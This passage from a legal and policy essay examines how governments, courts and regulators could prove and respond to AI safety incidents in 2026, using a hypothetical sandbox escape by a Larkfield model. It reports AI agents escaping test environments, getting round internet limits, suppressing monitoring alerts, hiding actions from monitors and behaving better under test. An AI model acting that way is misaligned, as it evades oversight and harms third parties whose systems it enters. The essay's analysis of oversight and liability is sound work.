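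Two additional facts would change the result. If capability tests showed that the model could shut down hospital networks, the escape would be strong evidence that Larkfield could not reliably contain it. If a copy of the model was still running on a computer outside Larkfield's control, the danger would clearly be present.

Larkfield holds most of the evidence about capability, and Section 8 does not give Commerce the power to demand it. Elsewhere, the bill lets Commerce require a new assessment by a licensed private verifier after a critical safety incident, but only if the developer is "very large," meaning it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For a smaller company, the Secretary might have to decide based only on what the developer chose to submit.

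The high bar for harm is sensibly meant to stop the government from shutting down a widely used model because of a minor accident. However, it also means the government may have no grounds for an emergency order after a near miss, even one that reveals a serious failure of control.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, rather than that there is a future risk. The Secretary could then order any proportionate action, including a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

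Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include conduct that need not cause any harm, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, or concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system. If a deployed model hid one trivial action from its monitor, that would be a covered incident, but any order would still have to be proportionate.

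*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the shutdown power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text the power doesn't depend on that ability. The bill comes closest to a test of future risk in a provision on technical preparations, which directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to build graduated controls, from slowing a model to shutting it down, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident.

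Requiring an incident suits a regulator that relies on disclosures, because disclosures are most credible when they describe past events. But it also stops the regulator from acting before an incident occurs. If a verifier discovered that a deployed model could disable a power grid and had no effective safeguards, Homeland Security could not use its emergency power until the model did something on the list.

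The bill probably would not cover Larkfield's escape, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) raises the same doubt about the attack on Hugging Face, which also began inside a test. The government could answer that a test ends when the model escapes it. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in "a controlled environment", and a freight company's computer is not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the whole episode was still a test. The best-known incidents of 2026 started in tests, so this exclusion would make the power weakest in the kind of case where recent experience suggests it is needed.

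Developers would have fewer protections than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill does not require the Secretary to hear the company first, specifies no standard of proof and sets no expiry date for an order. The company can petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the petition fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

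Neither bill was law in early December 2026. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Broadband Breakfast reported that by late November his co-author, Lori Trahan, had published an outline of a revised version but no text. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and its author, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, although members can reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats will control both chambers after that date, which improves the prospects of Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected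 caucus chair.

### A restriction without public evidence

The US government has already restricted frontier models without either bill. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive covering two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without publishing detailed evidence. A temporary suspension followed.

Export controls allow the government to restrict a system before the facts are settled because their purpose, unlike that of product safety rules, is to limit who can obtain a technology, particularly abroad. The evidence for them often comes from intelligence agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review that bind other federal agencies. To the extent that the directive relied on that Act, the government had no general duty to defend its evidence in public or before a judge.

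The government may have had evidence that it could not publish without helping an attacker. But without public evidence, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the directive was well founded, and a developer cannot correct errors in evidence it has not seen.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would see everything the Secretary relied on, and Congress would receive each order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but could redact them to protect security or trade secrets, with a justification for each redaction.

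Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block a restriction that bypassed it. The government could easily avoid this rule by giving a different ground. For example, a directive meant to keep a model away from a foreign military would probably remain valid even if officials were also worried about a catastrophe, unless the developer could show that this worry was a substantial part of the reason for the directive.

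### When developers restrict their own models

Developers can stop their own models without having to prove to anyone that the models are dangerous. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. One example in the policy's 2025 version is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

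Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, because no danger can be ruled out completely. The test works only if some evidence counts as ruling the danger out. If a model keeps failing at hacking tasks much easier than those in the definition, its developer can reasonably conclude that the model is below the Critical level. Once the model completes the easier tasks, the developer can no longer use that argument, even though nobody has shown that the model can do the harder ones. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

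The test restricts a model when the evidence for its safety runs out, which usually happens before anyone has good evidence of danger. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. A regulator that waited for this finding would have acted 25 days later than the company did. But one case in which caution proved right does not show how often the test would restrict a harmless model. OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the confirmation, in a public version that refuses advanced requests about hacking.

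Other pauses that summer followed incidents. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

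These pauses are evidence that companies can afford a short restriction, since they chose to pause despite fierce competition. They also suggest that an incident can justify a halt before anyone knows its cause. But a government cannot simply adopt the same test, because its incentives are different. A developer loses money when it pauses its own model, so it has a reason to avoid needless pauses, and it will probably pause too rarely because outsiders bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. A regulator loses almost nothing by suspending someone else's model, so it may do so too often. This difference is a good reason to require the regulator to publish its reasoning and face a hearing, even if its threshold for acting is as low as the developer's.

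Voluntary pauses also last only as long as the developer wants. OpenAI set the scope of its own pauses and the conditions for ending them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

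### Putting the burden on the developer

Legislators could make "cannot rule out" a legal rule by requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough before they test or release it. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are documents that give a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

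*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) adapts the method to AI. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case" that breaks a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, the developer might claim that it cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws, and would support that claim with test results.

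Ortega's proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery, and a government agency could coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. The definition includes near misses, as reporting rules in aviation and nuclear power do, because an event can disprove a safety claim without hurting anyone. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

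Extended to internal testing, this approach would deal with Larkfield's escape much better than Section 8 does. Suppose Larkfield had made three claims before the test:

1. The sandbox has no route to the internet.
2. If the model does get out, a monitor will alert staff within minutes.
3. Even outside the sandbox, the model lacks the skill to do serious harm.

Larkfield's letter disproves the first claim, and the two days that passed before staff noticed the traffic disprove the second. The third may still be true. If it was enough to justify the test on its own, Larkfield can continue the test. If the regulator approved the test because of the sandbox and the monitor, the approval no longer has any support, and Larkfield must stop until it has repaired the argument for the test.

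The regulator only has to show that a claim it relied on was false, and Larkfield's admission is enough to show that. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Section 8 requires the Secretary to go further and make a prediction about catastrophe based on the admission.

The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this idea. A very large developer would have to keep a licensed verifier to assess whether the developer's precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If new information meant that an earlier favourable assessment was "no longer valid", the verifier would have seven days to report this to the government. The developer would then have to describe how it would fix the problem. But the verifier would refer the case for an emergency order only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, so losing the evidence of safety would not be enough for a halt.

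### Whether anyone can prove that a model is safe

The main objection to safety cases is that developers can rarely prove safety. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a pass shows only that the model did nothing dangerous that time. If a model completes 3,000 independent tests without escaping, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would escape in fewer than about one in 1,000 such tests. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million tests without an escape. Even those results would mean little if the tests were unlike real use, or if the model recognised them and behaved better than usual. A rule that demanded certainty would keep every capable model switched off, the same fault Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

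This objection is a good reason not to require certainty, but it doesn't rule out safety cases, because a regulator can place the burden of proof on the developer without requiring that much proof. A regulator could ask Larkfield for reasonable grounds to believe that the chance of serious harm is below some stated level, and suspend the model only if Larkfield could not provide them. Larkfield could also make safety easier to prove by limiting how the model is used. It would be hard to show that a model is safe for anyone to use for any purpose, and much easier to show that it is safe on a computer with no network connection.

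Placing the burden on the developer is also practical. The developer has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them, so it can usually investigate an unanswered question faster and more cheaply than a regulator. A developer that bears the burden also gains nothing by running few tests.

The reply is less convincing for the worst risks. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because many valves have failed, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A safety case about such an event would depend heavily on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely.

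Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed serious design flaws that the case should have exposed.

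If an incident is any event that weakens one of a developer's claims, an AI developer would also be tempted to make few and vague claims so that it has few incidents. Larkfield might write that it uses "industry-leading containment", which an escape would not clearly disprove. A regulator would therefore have to approve the claims before the test and reject any that no event could contradict. It could also require Larkfield to state in advance which events would stop the test, such as any connection to an outside computer. After an escape, the regulator would need to establish only that the connection happened, which it could do within days using Larkfield's letter and the freight company's logs.

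## Proving a violation or a claim for damages

Larkfield's letter might be enough to justify stopping its tests, but a fine or damages would require proof of more than the escape Larkfield admits. For some fines, a regulator must prove that Larkfield broke a rule carelessly or on purpose. To win damages, the freight company must prove that Larkfield's carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused a loss.

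Officials who rely on public disclosures have acknowledged this gap. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded from the public record only that the company "may have violated" state and federal law (City & State PA, 2026).

| Route | What the other side must prove | Standard of proof | What Larkfield's letter supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
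| Civil penalty under California's SB 53 | A missing or late report, a false statement, or a departure from the developer's own framework | Balance of probabilities | The escape, and the date on which staff discovered it |
| Fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | Not stated in the Act, but probably higher than the balance of probabilities | The escape, and the two days it took staff to notice |
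| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order | A misleading statement that matters to consumers, or a practice likely to cause them substantial injury | Balance of probabilities | Proof that an earlier assurance was untrue, if Larkfield gave one |
| Damages | Careless conduct or a defective product, which caused a loss | Balance of probabilities | The intrusion, and the model's part in it |

### A civil penalty under SB 53

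SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so suppose Larkfield is one of them. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't specify a standard of proof, so courts would use California's default for civil cases, the balance of probabilities.

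Late reporting is the least promising violation to prove. Larkfield's escape probably fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident, in which case the company had no deadline for reporting it. If the escape did meet the definition, the letter would help the state show when the 15-day reporting period began.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose Larkfield announced in the spring that it ran its most dangerous tests on machines with no route to the internet. The letter shows that the announcement was wrong about at least one machine, but not that Larkfield had any reason to doubt it. An email from March in which an engineer warned about the server would be much stronger evidence, and the state would probably need a subpoena to get it.

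The letter could damage Larkfield most if the company has departed from its own framework, the document in which a large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks. Suppose the framework promises that a monitor will alert staff within an hour if a model under test reaches the internet. Larkfield has admitted that staff took two days to notice. That admission comes close to proving the violation by itself, because the state need not show that Larkfield meant to break the promise or that anyone was hurt. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", the state would need an expert to testify that two days was too long, and Larkfield would find an expert who disagreed.

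Some departures from a company's commitments can be proved without an incident report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of committing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and not doing so. Anyone can test that accusation by comparing OpenAI's promises with what it has published.

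In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Under that rule, the state could argue that Larkfield's two-day delay was a violation regardless of what its framework promised.

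### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community. The front page does not list SB 53, and state officials thought the attack had not met that law's reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed a broader bill and signed this one.

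OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state's complaint uses that figure against the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent is also not automatically unlawful, so the state further alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight.

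The state makes these claims "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a party believes something but does not know it first-hand. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

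According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This response may help OpenAI show that its precautions were reasonable, if no developer can yet prevent such escapes reliably. It is a weaker answer to a claim that OpenAI falsely assured the public that its tests were secure, because the assurance could be false even if other labs had the same problem.

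The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta has also asked for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

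### A fine under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover is €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the Act "intentionally or negligently".

Even if the Act covers Larkfield's test, which the company would dispute if it hadn't released the model, the Commission would still need to identify a duty that Larkfield failed to perform. The most likely one is the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. One copied file is poor evidence of such a failure, but two days of unnoticed internet access would be better.

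In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the requirement of intention or negligence in data protection law. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. The regulator doesn't have to prove that any particular manager knew. In another judgment that day, the Court held that a company can usually be fined for what a contractor does with data on its behalf. If the Court treats the AI Act similarly, Larkfield will gain little by blaming the contractor who configured the server. The Commission would still have to show that Larkfield should have known its precautions were inadequate, and the letter doesn't show that.

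In competition cases, which also involve very large fines, EU courts require precise and consistent evidence from the Commission and give the company the benefit of the doubt. They will probably do the same under Article 101 of the AI Act.

Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to a formal request for information, and such a fine may be easier to justify. Suppose the Commission asks how many files the model copied. Larkfield answers "one" without searching its logs, and the freight company's records show twelve. The Commission then has to prove only that the answer was wrong and that Larkfield was careless in giving it.

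The Hugging Face attack ended before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for it would be retroactive. That argument would not apply to a fine for anything the company failed to do after that date.

### An FTC case and the 2026 inquiry

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company intended this. Suppose Larkfield's website promised customers that it tested every model in a sealed environment. The letter is good evidence that the promise was untrue, but the FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers' choices. If Larkfield never made public claims about its tests, the letter does little to support a case of deception.

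A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC used its power to act against unfair practices in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, whose poor security let hackers steal the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. Larkfield's model copied only one file from one business, so the FTC would have to argue that such careless tests were likely to injure many people. That would require evidence about Larkfield's other tests and what its models can do.

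To issue a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, but to win it must prove the violation on the balance of probabilities. Even then it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general prohibition. It can order the company to change its conduct, then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

The FTC is still collecting evidence about the real incidents. It began an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as it confirmed to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover marketing materials,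 privacy policies and security incidents, and that the agency plans to seek testimony from senior executives. Marketing is relevant because, to prove deception, the FTC must show that an incident contradicted a promise the company made. By early December the FTC appeared not to have brought a case against either company.

The News International also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested holding developers liable for any harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that results in a hack. Under that rule, Larkfield's admission would prove nearly everything except the amount of harm. Current law on unfair practices requires more, because the FTC must also weigh a practice's benefits, and safety tests have obvious benefits.

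### A negligence claim by the freight company

To win a negligence claim, the freight company must prove that Larkfield owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused it a loss. The letter establishes that Larkfield's model broke in. Larkfield also admits in the letter that the server was badly configured, but this does not by itself prove a lack of reasonable care, because even a careful company can make a mistake that its checks miss.

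Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court left the warehouse owner to explain how this could have happened without negligence. The inference is reasonable because barrels rarely fall on people unless someone has been careless. The same inference is harder to draw from a sandbox escape, because models have escaped from several developers' tests and nobody knows how often this happens to a careful developer.

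Causation is also uncertain. The freight company has to show that it would probably have avoided the intrusion if Larkfield had taken reasonable care. Larkfield could reply that the model would have found another way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July a day after staff blocked their first route. If the freight company posted its own password on the public web page, most US states would also reduce its damages to reflect its share of the blame.

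The freight company's hardest task may be proving a loss. It noticed nothing and still has its file. It may have paid investigators after Larkfield contacted it, but California courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court denied such damages to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area. There are exceptions, and the company would have a stronger claim if the model had damaged its computer.

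Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Larkfield was careless, an 80 per cent chance that its carelessness caused the intrusion, and a 90 per cent chance that the freight company suffered a loss the law recognises. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three claims are true is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43 per cent. The freight company would still normally win, because American juries decide each element separately and each one is above 50 per cent. Legal theorists call this the conjunction paradox. An admission of the event may contribute little to such a case. The letter raises the probability of the intrusion to nearly 100 per cent, but the freight company must still prove carelessness, causation and loss.

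### Product liability

Under American product liability law, the freight company could sometimes win damages by showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, without proving that Larkfield was careless. But these rules generally apply to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and Larkfield was still testing its model.

OpenAI could raise the same defence over the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) says the company "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says most of the agents used a research prototype that it never intended to release. A claimant would have to prove otherwise or rely on negligence.

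Product claims fit released systems better. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists two counts of negligence and two of product liability in a case about harm to ChatGPT users. Even for released systems, courts still disagree about whether software is a product and whether a chatbot's words can be a defect. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A company's disclosure seldom proves personal liability, because it describes what the system did and not what one executive knew.

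### Why prosecution is harder

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on computer intrusion, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information, so prosecutors must prove intent as well as the intrusion. A model can't be a defendant, so they would need to prove that an employee of Larkfield intended the access. They could then hold the company responsible if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

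Larkfield's engineers meant to run a sealed test, so neither they nor Larkfield intended to enter the freight company's computer. The model's statement that it knew the task did not permit this can't establish intent, because the law has no established way to attribute a model's "knowledge" to its developer. The result might differ if staff had watched the model log in and let it continue because they wanted the results. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what those people knew and wanted, probably from internal messages. The difficulty of proving intent is a plausible legal answer to Schneier's question about why nobody had charged OpenAI, although negligence and consumer protection law remain available.

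### Using the developer's words in court

Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the American rule on admissions, lets the freight company offer Larkfield's letter, blog posts and engineers' messages about their work as evidence against Larkfield. The rule covers flattering statements too, and the speaker need not have seen the events.

Larkfield, however, can't normally use its own letter to prove that the contractor was to blame, because the letter is hearsay when Larkfield offers it. If the freight company reads out only the admission, Larkfield can insist on including other parts of the letter that the jury needs to understand it fairly. Larkfield can also call witnesses to contradict the admission. A jury can reject a statement in a letter, whereas a formal concession in a court filing normally ends the dispute on that point.

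California's state courts, where Bonta sued, have a somewhat narrower rule. They admit statements by people the company authorised to speak for it, which covers an official announcement, but an ordinary engineer's message might need another hearsay exception.

General warnings are also admissible. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies and their leaders on the danger of their products. For example, it quotes Anthropic's warning, in its filing for a stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

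Such warnings are evidence that a developer could foresee harm, but not that it took too few precautions. They can also weaken a claim of deception, since a company that has publicly called its models dangerous can say it hid nothing. California's complaint addresses this by citing both OpenAI's warnings and its assurances about safeguards. The state argues that the warnings show the attack was foreseeable, and that the assurances misled people who might otherwise have taken the warnings more seriously.

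### Repairs and post-incident reviews

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A claimant would like to argue that OpenAI should have had these measures in place before the attack.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a party takes measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody can use those measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. One reason is that a repair is weak evidence of fault. The committee that drafted the rule quoted an English judge's complaint about the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Another reason is to avoid discouraging repairs.

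The rule has large gaps. A court can admit evidence of a repair for another purpose, such as proving that a safer design was feasible when the defendant disputes it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. In a claim by Hugging Face, it would not exclude OpenAI's repairs in early July, because OpenAI made them before the attack. Those repairs could show that OpenAI already knew its agents were getting out.

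The law is less settled on whether the rule covers the investigation behind a repair. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question distinguish an analysis from a repair, reasoning that an analysis prevents nothing until someone acts on it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a case about a forestry machine that caught fire, the court held that Rule 407 did not exclude the manufacturer's later analysis. But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), a case about a death after a police chokehold, another appeals court treated an internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings as remedial measures and excluded them.

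The majority view follows the rule's wording more closely, which refers to measures that would have made the injury less likely. But a company can't make a good repair without first finding the cause, so admitting the analysis could discourage the repair too. Judges can reduce this problem by admitting the findings and removing the recommendations. If Larkfield's review concluded that nobody had checked the server since January and that staff should check it weekly, the jury would hear only the first part.

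California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The rule's scope could matter in Bonta's case. According to the Associated Press, his complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. It also cites a paper the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both look more like analyses than repairs, so OpenAI would have trouble excluding them under the rule.

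Developers cannot rely on a privilege to protect candid internal reviews. In 1970 a federal court in Washington refused to let a claimant see the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death, reasoning that doctors would be less frank if lawyers could read them later. Some courts built a "self-critical analysis" privilege on this decision. They usually require that the company expected the review to stay confidential when it wrote it and has kept it confidential since, which rules out anything it published. Many federal courts have refused to recognise the privilege. A California appeal court rejected it in 1996 because only the legislature can create new privileges in that state.

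A company can better protect an investigation from disclosure by having its lawyers run it, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery, and a court may order the company to disclose a report it would have commissioned anyway. A court did this in 2020 with a security firm's report on a data breach at Capital One. A developer worried about lawsuits might respond by asking investigators for a spoken briefing instead of a written report, which would leave regulators and other developers with less to learn from.

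### Refusing to answer

In the United States, a company has no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate itself. Larkfield could object that a subpoena was too broad or sought privileged advice, but it would have to hand over its logs even if they proved a crime. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the employee who keeps the logs would also have to produce them, even if doing so was personally incriminating. Prosecutors could not, however, tell a jury that that employee had produced them.

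Individuals have a right not to incriminate themselves, so executives questioned under oath by the FTC can decline to give answers that might do so. In a civil case, however, a court may be allowed to treat the refusal as evidence against them.

EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected cartel in the plastics industry, the Court of Justice held that a company must provide documents and factual information even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission cannot force it to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, which the Commission must prove itself. The Court upheld questions about when the producers met and who attended, but annulled questions that would have made Orkem admit to agreeing prices.

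Under the AI Act, the Commission could probably require Larkfield to state when its staff first saw the traffic and which computers the model had reached. It could not make the company answer "Why did you fail to take adequate precautions?" This protection is modest, since the Commission can prove a great deal from dates, logs and emails, and a developer gives it up by volunteering that it was negligent.

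### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and does not require the claimant to prove that the producer was careless.

The directive would not help the freight company, because only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Copying a company's file is none of these.

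Suppose instead that Larkfield sells a new model in Germany in 2027, and a woman in Munich uses it to organise the files on her home computer. Her family photographs disappear. A month later, Larkfield discloses that the model sometimes deletes files that its user did not ask it to touch. She must prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The disclosure is good evidence of a defect, but it does not prove that the model deleted her photographs, because she might have deleted them herself.

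Under the directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order Larkfield to disclose relevant evidence, such as the model's activity logs, while protecting trade secrets. Larkfield's public statement and the missing photographs would probably be enough.

The directive also lets the court presume some of what she must prove:

- The court presumes a defect if Larkfield fails to hand over the evidence, if the model broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
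- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

Larkfield can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing a log showing that the model was switched off when the photographs disappeared. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

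The directive leaves the ordinary standard of proof to each country, so the presumptions will matter most where that standard is high. German judges, for example, must normally be convinced that a claim is true, and finding it slightly more likely than not is not enough.

European courts must also consider any recall or other safety intervention when deciding whether a product was defective, although according to the directive's preamble, an intervention should not by itself create a presumption of defect. Rule 407 would usually keep Larkfield's own recall out of an American defect case. In the EU, a developer that withdraws its model as a precaution gives claimants some evidence of a defect, but much less than a full admission would.

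### Whether to make claims easier to prove

Consumer groups such as BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, wanted to go further and put the burden of proof on producers. The woman in Munich can't inspect Larkfield's model, and an expert could cost more than her photographs are worth. Larkfield has the logs and can read them cheaply. Unless claimants get help with proof, valid claims may fail because the developer holds the evidence, and developers will pay for too little of the harm they cause. The presumptions also give developers a reason to keep good records, since a developer that can show what its model did can more easily rebut a presumption.

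Manufacturers objected that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof and that terms such as "excessive difficulties" are vague. A developer that did not cause the harm could still have to pay for it if it can't prove this. Complying with a disclosure order is expensive even when the claim is weak, and some defendants will settle to avoid it. Small developers would find these costs harder to afford than large developers would.

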